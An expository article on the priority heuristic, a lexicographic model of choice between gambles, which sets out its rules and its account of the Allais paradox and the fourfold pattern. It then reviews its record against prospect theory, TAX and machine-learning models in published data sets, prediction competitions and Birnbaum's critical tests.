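# The Priority Heuristic: A Lexicographic Model of Risky Choice

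## The rule and the choice patterns it implies

The priority heuristic is a rule for choosing between two gambles, which are options that pay stated amounts of money with stated probabilities. A person using it compares the gambles on one feature at a time, starting with their minimum payoffs, and decides at the first difference that is large enough. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig proposed the rule in *The Priority Heuristic* (2006) to explain why people's choices depart so regularly from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. In the usual notation, ($500, .10) is a gamble that pays $500 with probability .10 and otherwise nothing.

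### Expected utility and its repairs

Seventeenth-century mathematicians judged a gamble by its expected value, which is each amount times its probability, summed over the outcomes:

EV = Σ pᵢxᵢ

By this measure ($500, .10) is worth $50. The St. Petersburg game shows that the measure can be a poor guide to what people will pay. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize starts at $1 and doubles with every further toss. Each possible length of the game adds 50 cents to the expected value, and the game has no maximum length, so the expected value is infinite. As *Choice Under Uncertainty* notes, even with a cap of a million tosses the expected value is $500,000, far more than a typical person would pay to play once.

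Daniel Bernoulli's answer, published in 1738, was to replace money by its utility u, which rises more and more slowly as the amounts grow:

EU = Σ pᵢu(xᵢ)

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived this formula from axioms about preferences. Transitivity requires that a person who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Independence requires that a preference between two options not depend on what they have in common, so someone who prefers "X with probability p, otherwise Z" to "Y with probability p, otherwise Z" must prefer X to Y. Two more technical axioms are completeness (a person can rank any two gambles, ties included) and continuity (if a gamble ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good).

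In 1953 Maurice Allais published a pair of problems in which most people break independence, and many more such cases followed. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, keeps the multiplying and adding but changes what goes into it:

V = Σ π(pᵢ)v(xᵢ)

The value function v flattens as gains and losses grow, and is steeper for losses than for gains. The weighting function π raises small probabilities and lowers moderate and large ones. Cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 version, has five adjustable numbers in these two functions. With the values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated, a .05 chance of a gain gets a weight of about .13 and a .95 chance gets about .79. Brandstätter and colleagues object that researchers only infer these weights from people's choices, by assuming that people multiply and add. If people do something else, the same choices can be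 explained without weights.

### Deciding on one feature at a time

The alternative also has predecessors. Herbert Simon described "satisficing", in which a person stops searching at the first option that passes an aspiration level. In 1956 Duncan Luce introduced the semiorder, a ranking that treats two things as equal when the difference between them is below a threshold. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) combined such a threshold with a fixed order of features and called the result a lexicographic semiorder.

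Tversky's example is an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that test scores are unreliable. The employer chooses the applicant with the higher IQ score if the scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise the more experienced one. Suppose three applicants have IQs of 120, 123 and 126, and six, four and two years of experience. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third because of experience, but prefers the third to the first because of intelligence, so this seemingly sensible rule produces circular preferences.

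In Ariel Rubinstein's 1988 similarity model, a person choosing between two gambles first checks whether one is better in both prize and probability. If neither is, the person checks whether the gambles are similar on one feature and dissimilar on the other, and decides on the dissimilar one. For example, ($900, .30) and ($400, .33) have similar probabilities but dissimilar prizes, so the person chooses the gamble with the larger prize. If neither step settles the choice, the model makes no prediction. Katsikopoulos and Gigerenzer (2008), in *One-reason decision-making*, suggest the priority heuristic as a possible third step.

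### The rule and the origin of its parts

For two gambles with two outcomes each and no losses, the rule uses three features, which Brandstätter and colleagues call "reasons": the minimum gain (the smallest amount a gamble can pay), the probability of that minimum gain, and the maximum gain.

1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least one tenth of the largest gain in either gamble, choose the gamble with the higher minimum gain.
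2. Otherwise compare the probabilities of the minimum gains. If they differ by at least .10, choose the gamble with the lower probability.
3. Otherwise choose the gamble with the higher maximum gain, however small its lead.

The aspiration level is the difference large enough to end a comparison. For money, it is one tenth of the top prize, rounded to the nearest prominent number, meaning a power of ten, its half or its double (1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and so on). If the top prize is $190, one tenth is $19 and the aspiration level is $20.

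A two-outcome gamble has two amounts and two probabilities, which a person could consider in 24 orders. Since the probabilities add up to one, only one of them is needed, which leaves three features and six orders. Brandstätter and colleagues put an amount first because earlier research suggested that amounts matter more than probabilities. In one such study, people's cardiac activity before an electric shock depended largely on how strong the shock would be, not on how likely it was. They put the minimum amount before the maximum because people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain, and looking at the maximum first would make them seek risk.

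Forty-one students at the University of Linz took part in an experiment to decide between the last two orders. They faced four problems in which the minimum gain was always zero and the other two reasons pointed in opposite directions. In one, 88% preferred €500 with probability .50 to €2,500 with probability .10. In another, 80% preferred €220 with probability .90 to €500 with probability .40. Averaged over the four problems, 81% chose the gamble with the lower probability of the minimum gain, so probability comes second in the order. The experiment does little more than separate these two orders, because expected values were equal or nearly equal in every pair and a person with Bernoulli's flattening utility curve would have made the same choices as the majority.

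Both aspiration levels are based on one tenth, which is one order of magnitude in the base-ten number system. The level for money grows with the prizes, because a guaranteed $100 is attractive next to an even chance of $200 but not next to an even chance of $2,000. Probability always runs from 0 to 1, so its level stays at .10. Brandstätter and colleagues call the money level "a first, crude estimate", but they keep the fraction constant instead of fitting it to data. They report that the heuristic predicts the majority choice, the option that most participants pick, in 87% of 260 published problems.

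For losses the rule is the same, with "loss" in place of "gain". The better gamble is the one with the lower loss, or with the higher probability of the minimum loss. When every outcome is a loss or zero, the minimum loss is the best outcome, so the rule first compares the gambles' best outcomes instead of their worst. In a legal example, a plaintiff can settle for $200,000 or go to trial with an even chance of winning $400,000, and the defendant faces the same amounts as losses. The aspiration level is $50,000 (one tenth of $400,000, rounded). The minimum gain is $200,000 for settling and $0 for going to trial. This difference exceeds the aspiration level, so the rule predicts that the plaintiff will settle. The minimum losses are the same amounts, so it predicts that the defendant will go to trial. Most law students who took these roles chose as predicted.

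For gambles with more than two outcomes, the heuristic adds a fourth reason, the probability of the maximum gain, and maximum gains must then also differ by the aspiration level to settle the choice. It ignores the outcomes between the minimum and the maximum. Given a sure 95 or a gamble with twenty equally likely prizes from 0 to 190, it predicts the sure 95 based on the minimum gain alone, and 28 of 30 participants chose it. For gambles that mix gains and losses, the aspiration level is one tenth of the largest amount, whether gain or loss. The heuristic predicts that people will choose an even chance of losing 50 or winning 150 over an even chance of losing 125 or winning 225, because the worst outcomes differ by 75 and the aspiration level is 20. Brandstätter and colleagues tested the extension to mixed gambles on only twelve problems and left open whether it is adequate.

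The rule applies when the larger expected value is at most about twice the smaller and neither gamble dominates the other, meaning that neither is at least as good in every respect. *One-reason decision making in risky choice* discusses a doubt raised by Marc Rieger and Mei Wang, who question why dominance is excluded when any heuristic should handle it smoothly. Without the exclusion, the rule can select a dominated gamble. Suppose one gamble pays $100 with probability .20 and $9 otherwise, and the other pays $8 or nothing with equal chances. The minimum gains differ by $9, just under the aspiration level of $10. The probabilities of the minimum gains are .80 and .50, so the three steps lead to the second gamble, which can never pay more than $8.

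### Allais, certainty and the fourfold pattern

In Allais's first problem, A pays 100 million for sure, while B pays 500 million with probability .10, 100 million with probability .89 and nothing with probability .01. His second problem removes a .89 chance of 100 million from both options, so C pays 100 million with probability .11 and D pays 500 million with probability .10. Most people choose A over B and D over C.

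No utility function allows someone to prefer both A to B and D to C. A preference for A over B means, after subtracting .89u(100m) from both expected utilities, that .11u(100m) is greater than .10u(500m) + .01u(0). A preference for D over C means that .11u(100m) is less than that sum.

The priority heuristic predicts both choices. In the first problem, the minimum gains of 100 million and 0 differ by more than the aspiration level of 50 million, so the heuristic predicts A at the first step. In the second, both minimum gains are 0 and their probabilities, .89 and .90, are too close to decide the choice, so the heuristic predicts D, which has the higher maximum gain. Strictly, the rule does not apply to this second pair, because the expected values, 11 million and 50 million, are too far apart, but expected value also predicts D. Expected utility theory links the two choices without predicting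 which option a person will take in either.

The certainty effect follows in the same way. Kahneman and Tversky found that 80% of participants preferred 3,000 for sure to 4,000 with probability .80. When they divided both chances of winning by four, 65% preferred 4,000 at .20 to 3,000 at .25. The heuristic decides the first choice by the minimum gains, because they differ by 3,000, which exceeds the aspiration level of 500. In the second, the probabilities of getting nothing are .80 and .75, which are too close to decide the choice, so the heuristic predicts the gamble with the larger prize.

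In the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes, people tend to seek risk when a gain is unlikely (as with lottery tickets) or a loss is likely, and to avoid it when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely (as with insurance). Tversky and Craig Fox measured the pattern with certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that people find as good as a gamble. Brandstätter and colleagues turned each of the four cases into a choice between the gamble and a sure amount equal to its expected value. The aspiration level for money is $10 in all four choices.

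| Gamble against sure amount | Minimum outcomes | Probabilities of the minimum | The rule gives | Median certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win $100 at .05, or $5 | 0 and 5: too close | .95 and 1.00: too close | Gamble, on maximum gain | $14 |
| Win $100 at .95, or $95 | 0 and 95: decisive | Not needed | Sure $95 | $78 |
| Lose $100 at .05, or $5 | 0 and 5: too close | .95 and 1.00: too close | Sure loss, on maximum loss | −$8 |
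| Lose $100 at .95, or $95 | 0 and 95: decisive | Not needed | Gamble | −$84 |

All four predictions match the measurements. People value a .05 chance of $100 at $14, well above its expected value of $5, and would accept a sure loss of $8 to avoid a gamble with an expected loss of $5. Prospect theory explains such choices by proposing that people overweight the .05 probability. Under the priority heuristic, the first two comparisons don't settle the choice, so people pick the unlikely gain for its larger prize.

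### Five gambles in a circle

Tversky designed five gambles to detect people using a lexicographic semiorder. The probability of winning rises from 7/24 to 11/24 across the gambles, and the prize falls by 25 cents at each step.

| Gamble | Prize | Probability of winning | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | $5.00 | .29 | $1.46 |
| b | $4.75 | .33 | $1.58 |
| c | $4.50 | .38 | $1.69 |
| d | $4.25 | .42 | $1.77 |
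| e | $4.00 | .46 | $1.83 |

Every gamble has a minimum gain of zero, so the next step is to compare probabilities. Neighbouring gambles differ by about .04, which is under the threshold, so the larger prize decides, and the rule predicts a over b, b over c, c over d, and d over e. The probabilities of a and e differ by about .17, which is above the threshold, so the rule predicts e over a.

A theory that gives each gamble one fixed value cannot produce this intransitive pattern. If V(a) is greater than V(b), V(b) is greater than V(c), and so on down to V(e), then V(a) is greater than V(e), because "greater than" is transitive. This holds for any utility or weighting function, so it applies to expected utility, cumulative prospect theory and the transfer-of-attention-exchange model, Michael Birnbaum's weighted average in which weight moves between better and worse outcomes. The priority heuristic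 can produce the pattern because it looks at the differences between two gambles instead of assigning each gamble a value. Four differences that are each too small to count add up to one that is large enough to count.

Tversky showed the probabilities as sectors on a disc, without numbers, so that nobody could calculate expected values exactly. On average, his eight participants chose a over b 65% of the time, b over c, c over d and d over e 73 to 75% of the time, and a over e 37% of the time. The rule matches nine of the ten majority choices, missing only a against d, where the split was 51 to 49. But Tversky had picked the eight from eighteen students because they leaned towards this pattern in a first session. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) also disputes that anyone has shown real intransitivity beyond reasonable doubt.

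### What follows from the rule in general

The numbers in worked examples may have been chosen to fit the rule, so Katsikopoulos and Gigerenzer proved when each choice pattern must appear. Their proofs use a slightly simplified rule that omits rounding and requires a difference to exceed the aspiration level, not just reach it.

For problems built like Allais's, the heuristic implies the paradox exactly when the smaller prize is more than a tenth of the larger one and the risky option in the first pair has less than a .10 chance of paying nothing. In Allais's problem, the ratio of the prizes is .20 and the chance of getting nothing is .01. The heuristic also implies a switch in preferences between some pairs when the second pair reduces both chances of winning by the same factor. If the expected values within each pair are equal, the switch occurs when the gap between the two options' chances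 of paying nothing is above .10 in the first pair and below .10 in the second. Kahneman and Tversky's participants preferred a .90 chance of 3,000 to a .45 chance of 6,000, where the gap is .45, but preferred a .001 chance of 6,000 to a .002 chance of 3,000, where the gap is .001.

The rule implies the fourfold pattern and also fixes the exact probability at which preferences switch. When the choice is between a gamble on a single prize and its expected value for sure, the rule selects the sure amount if and only if the probability of winning is above .10, whether the prize is $10 or $10 million. If the gamble pays either a larger amount x or a smaller amount y, the switch comes when the probability of x is .1x/(x − y), which is .20 for prizes of $100 and $50. For losses, every preference reverses. These predictions are risky for a theory of behaviour because it has no parameter to adjust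 if people switch at other probabilities.

Katsikopoulos and Gigerenzer also tested the rule against the axioms. It satisfies completeness and a form of monotonicity. When two gambles have the same possible prizes, the rule never picks the one that puts less probability on the higher prizes. Choosing the gamble that can never pay more than $8 doesn't violate this, because its prizes differ from those of its rival. Transitivity requires that a rule that picks A over B and B over C also picks A over C. This holds when the probability of the minimum gain decides both of the first two choices, but can fail when the maximum gain decides either. The rule violates continuity because two gambles with different maximum gains never tie.

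The rule also violates betweenness, the requirement that a mixture of two gambles rank between them. Suppose the first gamble pays 5 with probability .6 and otherwise 1, and the second pays 20 with probability .4 and otherwise 2. The rule chooses the first because its minimum gain is less likely. Now suppose the first gamble is compared with a mixture that gives a .9 chance of playing it and a .1 chance of playing the second. The minimum gain is 1 in both options, and its probability is .36 in the mixture and .40 in the first gamble, which is too close to decide the choice. The rule therefore prefers the mixture to both original gambles, choosing it over the first because its maximum gain is 20 rather than 5.

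Drechsler, Katsikopoulos and Gigerenzer (2014), in *Axiomatizing bounded rationality*, worked in the other direction and asked which axioms characterise a rule of this kind. They took gambles with equal minimum gains, so that only the probability p of the maximum gain and its amount y remain. Their seven axioms drop transitivity of preference. In its place they require that the relation "this probability beats that one whatever the prizes" be a semiorder, and that prizes alone decide between probabilities too close to tell apart. The axioms guarantee a scale φ for probabilities, a threshold δ and a scale ψ for prizes, such that (y₁, p₁) is at least as good as (y₂, p₂) exactly when

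- φ(p₁) > φ(p₂) + δ(p₂), or
- the two probabilities lie within the threshold of each other and ψ(y₁) ≥ ψ(y₂).

Using plain probabilities and amounts as the scales, with a threshold of .1, yields the priority heuristic. Other thresholds yield related heuristics that could suit different people. Drechsler and colleagues derive one new prediction from the axioms, which is that people should struggle to distinguish nearby probabilities but should be able to distinguish any two maximum gains, however close.

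### Whether the rule avoids trade-offs

The theorem leaves out the rule's first step. Birnbaum (2010), in *Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making*, argues that this step contradicts the claim that the priority heuristic makes no trade-offs. A $10 difference in minimum gains decides the choice when the largest prize is $100, but not when it is $1,000. The effect of a difference in minimum gains therefore depends on the size of the largest prize, and Birnbaum calls this dependence a trade-off.

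An example supports the objection. Between $30 for sure and ($200, .15), the aspiration level is $20, so the rule picks the sure amount. If the prize rises to $400 and nothing else changes, the level becomes $50 and the minimum gains no longer decide the choice. The rule then picks the gamble because its minimum gain is less likely, .85 against 1.00. The larger prize has compensated for a worse minimum, which could not happen under a lexicographic semiorder with a fixed threshold for the minimum gain. The claim still holds in a narrower sense, since the rule never multiplies an amount by a probability or adds up the results. Birnbaum acknowledges that in an experiment on two-outcome gambles where the largest prize stays the same throughout, the priority heuristic is one of the lexicographic semiorders, so any result that refutes all of them refutes it too.

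## How well it predicts choices in existing data

To test whether the priority heuristic predicts choices between ordinary gambles, beyond a handful of famous anomalies, Brandstätter and colleagues applied it to 260 problems from four sets that other researchers had already published. A model scored a point for predicting the majority choice, whether the majority was 51% or 95%, and half a point if it favored neither gamble.

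### The four contests

The main competing models were cumulative prospect theory, the transfer-of-attention-exchange model (TAX) and Lola Lopes's security-potential/aspiration theory, which combines a weighted sum with the chance of reaching some target amount. The tests also included ten simpler heuristics, such as minimax, which always picks the gamble with the higher minimum gain. The three theories used parameter values that researchers had estimated from other problems. Cumulative prospect theory had two or three such sets of values in each test, so the table gives the range and average of its results.

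| Problems | Number | Priority heuristic | Cumulative prospect theory, borrowed parameters | The same, fitted to these problems | Security-potential/aspiration | TAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and Tversky, simple gambles | 14 | 100% | 50–71% (64%) | – | 36% | 71% |
| Lopes and Oden, five outcomes | 90 | 87% | 67–87% (73%) | 87% | – | 63% |
| Tversky and Kahneman, certainty equivalents | 56 | 89% | 75–80% (79%) | 91% | 73% | – |
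| Erev and colleagues, random gambles | 100 | 85% | 75–89% (82%) | 99% | 88% | 74% |
| All | 260 | 87% | 77% | – | 79% | 69% |

Lopes and Oden paired six lotteries in all 15 possible ways. They repeated the 15 pairs with $50 added to every amount and again with every amount multiplied by 1.145, then repeated all 45 problems with losses instead of gains. Because the 90 problems are variations on 15, they are weaker evidence than 90 independent problems would be. Still, the rule did as well here as the best version of cumulative prospect theory with parameters borrowed from other studies, even though it ignores the three middle outcomes of every lottery.

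Brandstätter and colleagues inferred the 56 choices in the third set from Tversky and Kahneman's certainty equivalents rather than observing them, using the same conversion as for the fourfold pattern. For example, a gamble that pays $100 with probability .90 and otherwise $50 has an expected value of $95. Participants valued it at only $83, so presumably they would prefer $95 for sure. The heuristic also predicts this choice, because the minimum gains of $50 and $95 differ by more than the aspiration level of $10. For gambles with a single prize, this test repeats the fourfold-pattern test.

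Ido Erev and colleagues drew the amounts and probabilities for the last 100 problems at random. Almost every minimum gain was zero, so the priority heuristic's first reason, the difference in minimum gains, could rarely settle the choice. This was the only set in which any theory with parameters estimated from other data predicted choices better than the heuristic.

The overall scores leave out the Lopes and Oden set for security-potential/aspiration theory and the certainty equivalents for TAX, because each model's parameters came from the data left out. This makes little difference to the comparison, since the priority heuristic scores 87 to 88% with either set left out. Most of the simpler heuristics did no better than chance, and minimax scored 49%.

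### Fitted and borrowed parameters

Fitting a model means adjusting its parameters until it matches data already in hand, while predicting means setting the parameters before looking at the data. A model with five adjustable parameters can overfit, which means it matches chance patterns in one sample along with the real regularities and then does worse on the next sample. Cumulative prospect theory scored between 87% and 99% when fitted to three sets of contest problems, but averaged 73% to 82% on the same sets with parameters taken from other studies.

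Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig argue in *Postscript*, a reply to their critics, that fitting alone is an inadequate test. They describe choosing a model as choosing between variance and bias. A flexible model has variance because its estimates change with the sample, while a rule with fixed parameters has bias because it misses whatever its form cannot express. They accept the bias and expect other heuristics to make up for it.

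Even without overfitting, borrowed parameters can predict poorly if they were estimated from prizes of a very different size. With Tversky and Kahneman's values, doubling a prize multiplies its subjective value by 1.84. With the values from Erev's random gambles, where the largest prize was 100 points worth about a cent each, doubling it multiplies the value by only 1.26. In the second certainty-effect problem, most participants preferred 4,000 with probability .20 to 3,000 with probability .25. Tversky and Kahneman's parameters give these gambles values of about 386 and 334, so the theory predicts the majority choice. Erev's give them values of about 3.86 and 4.08, so it predicts the minority choice. The theory can therefore account for the majority choice, but parameters estimated from prizes of about a dollar at most don't carry over to prizes in the thousands. It would be fairer to estimate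 the parameters on some problems from a set and test the theory's predictions on the others.

The priority heuristic has fixed parameters, but it still depends on earlier findings. The tendency to avoid risk with gains guided the order of its reasons, and that tendency also appears in many of the test problems.

### When expected values differ

The rule fails badly on one of the random problems. Gamble A pays 88 with probability .74, and gamble B pays 19 with probability .86. Both minimum gains are zero. The probabilities of getting nothing are .26 and .14, a difference of .12, so the rule stops there and picks B. Most participants picked A, which has an expected value of 65.1, against 16.3 for B. The rule would still pick B if A paid 88,000, because it stops before comparing the maximum gains.

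To see how general the problem was, Brandstätter and colleagues tested 450 choice problems from Barbara Mellers and colleagues (1992), in which expected values vary widely and every minimum gain is zero. They divided the problems into quarters by the ratio of the larger expected value to the smaller. Where the ratio averaged 1.0, the priority heuristic beat every competitor, by margins ranging from 16 percentage points over security-potential/aspiration theory to 40 over TAX. It was still ahead of the three theories where the ratio averaged 1.8. Once the ratio exceeded about two, the three theories predicted choices better than the heuristic, which was right only slightly more than half the time in the top quarter, where the ratio averaged 5.8. For these larger ratios, choosing the higher expected value predicted people's choices about as well as the best of the theories.

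Brandstätter and colleagues conclude that people use the heuristic for difficult choices and something else for easy ones. People wouldn't need to calculate expected values to do this, because they might look over the reasons first and turn to the heuristic only if no difference stands out. But the cut-off of two came from the choice data, and Birnbaum's *New tests of cumulative prospect theory and the priority heuristic* (2008) compares such conditions to estimated parameters.

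The limit also affects how to read the 87%, because in 160 of the 260 problems the two options have equal or similar expected values, which is where the rule does best. Expected value was not among the models tested. It could have predicted little better than chance on most of those 160 problems, but it might have done well on the random ones. Brandstätter and colleagues illustrate the random set with a choice between a 49% chance of 77 and a 17% chance of 98. The expected values are about 38 and 17, so the rule and expected value both favour the first gamble, and a correct prediction there would not be evidence for one over the other.

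### Disputes over which problems count

In *What is behind the Priority Heuristic?* (2008), a mathematical comment published in the same journal as the original paper, Rieger and Wang question why a heuristic should need to exclude choices in which one gamble dominates the other. Their doubt matters for the rule's scores as well as for the theory, because the exclusion removes from the test some problems that the rule gets wrong by construction. Suppose two gambles both pay $100 with probability .20 and nothing with probability .20. With the remaining probability of .60, one pays $50 and the other $40. The first gamble is better, but all four of the rule's reasons are tied, so the rule does not choose between them.

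Birnbaum found that the priority heuristic predicted fewer than half of the majority choices in three of his own studies, published in 1998, 1999 and 2004, before the heuristic existed. In some problems, at least 90% of participants chose the dominant gamble, while the heuristic predicted indifference. In others, about 70% of undergraduates chose the dominated gamble, while the heuristic predicted the dominant one.

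In *Risky choice with heuristics* (2008), Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig replied that they intend the rule only for hard choices without dominance. This addresses the dominance problems but not the 1998 study. According to Birnbaum, the ratios of expected values in that study lay inside the permitted range, and the rule still missed more than half of the majority choices. Brandstätter and colleagues repeated part of the study and got the same result. They proposed that people had used a different heuristic, because many of the problems contained equally likely outcomes.

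Brandstätter and colleagues themselves quote another failure within the rule's range, from Birnbaum's 2004 work. Participants chose an urn and won the prize attached to a marble drawn from it:

- Urn A held 85 marbles worth $100, 10 worth $50 and another 5, of a different colour, also worth $50.
- Urn B held 85 marbles worth $100, another 10, of a different colour, also worth $100, and 5 worth $7.

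The expected values are $92.50 and $95.35, and neither urn dominates. The rule picks A because the minimum gains differ by $43, but 63% of participants picked B. When Birnbaum gave marbles with the same prize the same colour, so that A had 15 worth $50 and B had 95 worth $100, the rule still picked A, but only 20% of participants picked B. Expected utility and cumulative prospect theory cannot explain the reversal either, because the probability of each prize did not change. TAX predicts it because, in that model, splitting an outcome into two parts increases its total weight.

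Birnbaum designed many of his problems to expose failures of cumulative prospect theory, so they are not a neutral sample. Brandstätter and colleagues point out that someone can always construct problems that a given model will fail, and say this is why they chose sets built to support rival models. But those sets also favour gambles with close expected values. Neither 87% nor "fewer than half" is a good estimate of how often the rule would correctly predict choices between gambles that nobody had picked to make a point.

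### Prediction competitions

Competitions come closer to such an estimate. Erev and colleagues organised one in 2015, using a space of problems that includes both the classic anomalies and many ordinary gambles. *Behavior-Based Machine-Learning* (2016) counts 14 variants of the organisers' own model among the 25 submissions. The follow-up in 2018 used 270 problems, including the 150 from 2015, and had data on 694,500 decisions by 926 people. An algorithm generated the new problems, and entrants had to submit working code before they saw the 60 problems that the organisers would use to test it.

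Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, used these data to test the priority heuristic. They included only problems with stated probabilities and choices made before any feedback. They fitted the parameters of cumulative prospect theory to 182 problems, then tested all the models on another 48. The priority heuristic has no parameters to fit. Because it is meant only for problems where the ratio between the options' expected values is no more than two, they used the option with the higher expected value as its prediction above that ratio.

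| Model | Mean squared error | Equivalent number of observations |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | .0100 | 15.24 |
| Cumulative prospect theory, probabilistic | .0198 | 7.24 |
| Decision by sampling | .0434 | 3.20 |
| Cumulative prospect theory, all-or-nothing | .1406 | 0.97 |
| Priority heuristic | .2378 | 0.57 |

BEAST, the organisers' model, adds an estimate of a gamble's expected value to the average of a few imagined draws from it, some of them biased towards the worst outcome. Decision by sampling counts how often an amount or probability compares favourably with others, including ones from memory. The right-hand column shows how many people a researcher would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's as well as the model does. This number is less than one for the priority heuristic.

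Part of this poor score comes from the measure. The models had to predict the share of people choosing each option, but the priority heuristic predicts either everyone or no one, apart from ties. If 70% of people choose the option it favours, the squared error is .09, and if 30% do, it is .49. A forecast of 50% would have an error of only .04 in both cases. However, the all-or-nothing version of cumulative prospect theory is penalised in the same way, and its error was much smaller. Real splits vary, but as a rough conversion, if every problem had split 70 to 30, the two errors would mean that the priority heuristic predicted the majority choice in about 63% of problems and this version of cumulative prospect theory in about 87%.

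This result reverses the ranking from the 2006 contests. Overfitting cannot explain it, because cumulative prospect theory was predicting problems it had not been fitted to. Unlike in 2006, however, its parameters came from the same kinds of problems and participants as the choices it predicted. The problems were also less favourable to the priority heuristic, since many mixed gains with losses, and the heuristic had little earlier support on such problems. The two-to-one limit also suits these problems poorly, because it treats expected values of 1 and 3 shekels as far apart and values of 20 and 35 as close.

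Plonsky and colleagues also gave each model's prediction and twelve numbers describing the problem to a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees. With the priority heuristic's prediction, the error fell to .0375, still the highest of the five. The twelve numbers may account for most of the improvement.

### Models learned from large data sets

The winner of the 2018 competition combined BEAST with machine learning. The one entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th out of 20. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the work, reports that the winning model, now called BEAST-GB, also beats neural networks and dozens of behavioural models on two large data sets.

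Much larger datasets of choices now let researchers search for theories automatically. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) concludes from one such dataset that machine learning can predict decisions better than existing theories if it has enough data, and that psychological theory is still likely to help. Peterson and colleagues (2021) released choices13k, which has about 50 choices for each of 8,931 problems with known probabilities. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) searched these data for formulas and compared the results with expected utility and prospect theory, but not with the priority heuristic. A rediscovered form of prospect theory matched people's preferences 82.4% of the time. The best formula compares the two gambles directly and counts only the advantages of each, which makes it more like the priority heuristic than a formula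 that values each gamble separately. But it also transforms and combines amounts and probabilities, which the priority heuristic never does.

In 2025, Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model further trained on human choices. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a critical comment, puts the training data at over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks, and notes that Centaur outperformed the specialised model for every task. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that Centaur is much better at predicting a person's next choice from their previous ones than at producing realistic behaviour by itself. Centaur's accuracy is a benchmark for other models, but it doesn't show the steps people go through when they choose, which the priority heuristic was supposed to describe.

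Seror (2026), in *How Many Mechanisms?*, provides more direct evidence on simple rules by asking how few of them could account for each person's choices. The study's eight rules do not include the priority heuristic, but they do include two of its ingredients, choosing the better worst case and choosing the better best case, both without an aspiration level. In the 2018 competition data, the most useful single rule was salience, which follows the largest contrast between payoffs, followed by comparing the most likely payoffs and then minimising regret. The best set of four rules also included the best-case rule, but not the worst-case rule, which corresponds to the priority heuristic's first step.

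The overall pattern was weak, however. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rules scored only .028 higher in accounting for people's choices than two trivial rules, "take the left option" and "take the right option". Seror also used choices that people made after seeing earlier outcomes, whereas the priority heuristic concerns gambles known only from a description. Even so, comparing the most likely payoffs had done no better than chance in 2006, so the ranking of simple rules depends heavily on the problems and on how people encounter them.

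## Experiments built to test the rule, and records of attention

How well a model predicts choices compared with its rivals depends on which problems researchers pick and which parameters they give the rivals. Researchers can avoid both dependencies with a critical test, in which they look for choices that violate a property that every model in a family must satisfy, whatever its thresholds. Birnbaum built such tests for lexicographic semiorders, which compare options one feature at a time.

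### Properties that every lexicographic semiorder must satisfy

Two-outcome gambles can differ in their lowest prize, highest prize and the probability of the highest prize. People could consider these features in six orders, and each person could have different thresholds. In 2010 Birnbaum tested three properties that hold for any order and any thresholds.

The first is priority dominance, which means that if the feature a person considers first settles a choice, no change in the other features can reverse it. A person who looks first at the lowest prizes, and finds the difference between $20 and $0 large enough to decide, must prefer a .10 chance of $98, otherwise $20, to a .10 chance of $100, otherwise nothing. The same person must also prefer a .10 chance of $22, otherwise $20, to a .99 chance of $100, otherwise nothing.

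Integrative independence means that if two changes are each too small to reverse a choice, they cannot reverse it together. If people still take a risky gamble when its chance of winning falls, and still take it when its lowest prize falls, they should still take it when both fall.

Interactive independence means that if two gambles share a feature, changing it by the same amount in both should not affect which one a person prefers. For example, someone who prefers a gamble paying $55 or $20 to one paying $95 or $5 when the higher prize has a .10 chance in both must still prefer the first gamble when that chance is .90 in both.

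Lexicographic semiorders can violate transitivity, but theories that give each gamble a fixed value cannot. Transitivity is therefore the only one of the four tests that could favor the semiorders. In the other three, Birnbaum's own model, TAX, can produce any pattern the semiorders allow, so those tests could count against the semiorders but never against TAX.

People also make mistakes when choosing, so a few violations prove little. Birnbaum estimated how often they make mistakes by asking the same question twice. If a person has a settled preference but errs with probability e each time, the chance of two different answers is 2e(1 − e). When choosing between a gamble that paid $98 or $20 and one that paid $100 or nothing, 27 of 238 students changed their answer, which gives an error rate of about 6%. Given the error rate, researchers can also use the repeated answers to estimate how many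 people truly prefer each gamble.

### What people chose

Those 238 students answered eight questions twice each in the test of priority dominance. An estimated 93% truly preferred $98 or $20 to the small chance of $100, but only 10% preferred $22 or $20 to the .99 chance of $100. Someone who looks first at the highest prizes could also switch like this, so other questions held the highest prizes or the probabilities fixed. Birnbaum worked out the answers predicted by 480 versions of a lexicographic semiorder, which covered all six orders and every relevant range of thresholds. Only 15 students matched any one version both times, including four who matched the priority heuristic, while 96 students gave all sixteen answers that TAX had predicted with parameters from earlier research.

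A second study, with 242 students, tested integrative independence. Across one set of four choices, the chance of winning $100 and the lowest prizes changed, first separately and then together.

| Risky gamble | Safe gamble (even chances) | Chose the safe gamble |
|---|---|---|
| $100 at .90, otherwise $50 | $51 or $50 | 11% |
| $100 at .10, otherwise $50 | $51 or $50 | 33% |
| $100 at .90, otherwise $0 | $51 or $10 | 22% |
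| $100 at .10, otherwise $0 | $51 or $10 | 79% |

Neither change alone shifted the majority's choice, but the two together did. The priority heuristic implies that either change is enough, and eight students chose that way. Ninety-nine chose the safe gamble only in the last row, a pattern that no lexicographic semiorder allows.

Switching between semiorders from one question to the next would not explain these choices. Every semiorder that picks the safe gamble in the last row also picks it in at least one of the two middle rows, so the percentages in the middle rows would have to add up to at least 79, but they add up to 55. Tests of the other pairs of features gave similar results, although Birnbaum considers the one on lowest and highest prizes the least convincing.

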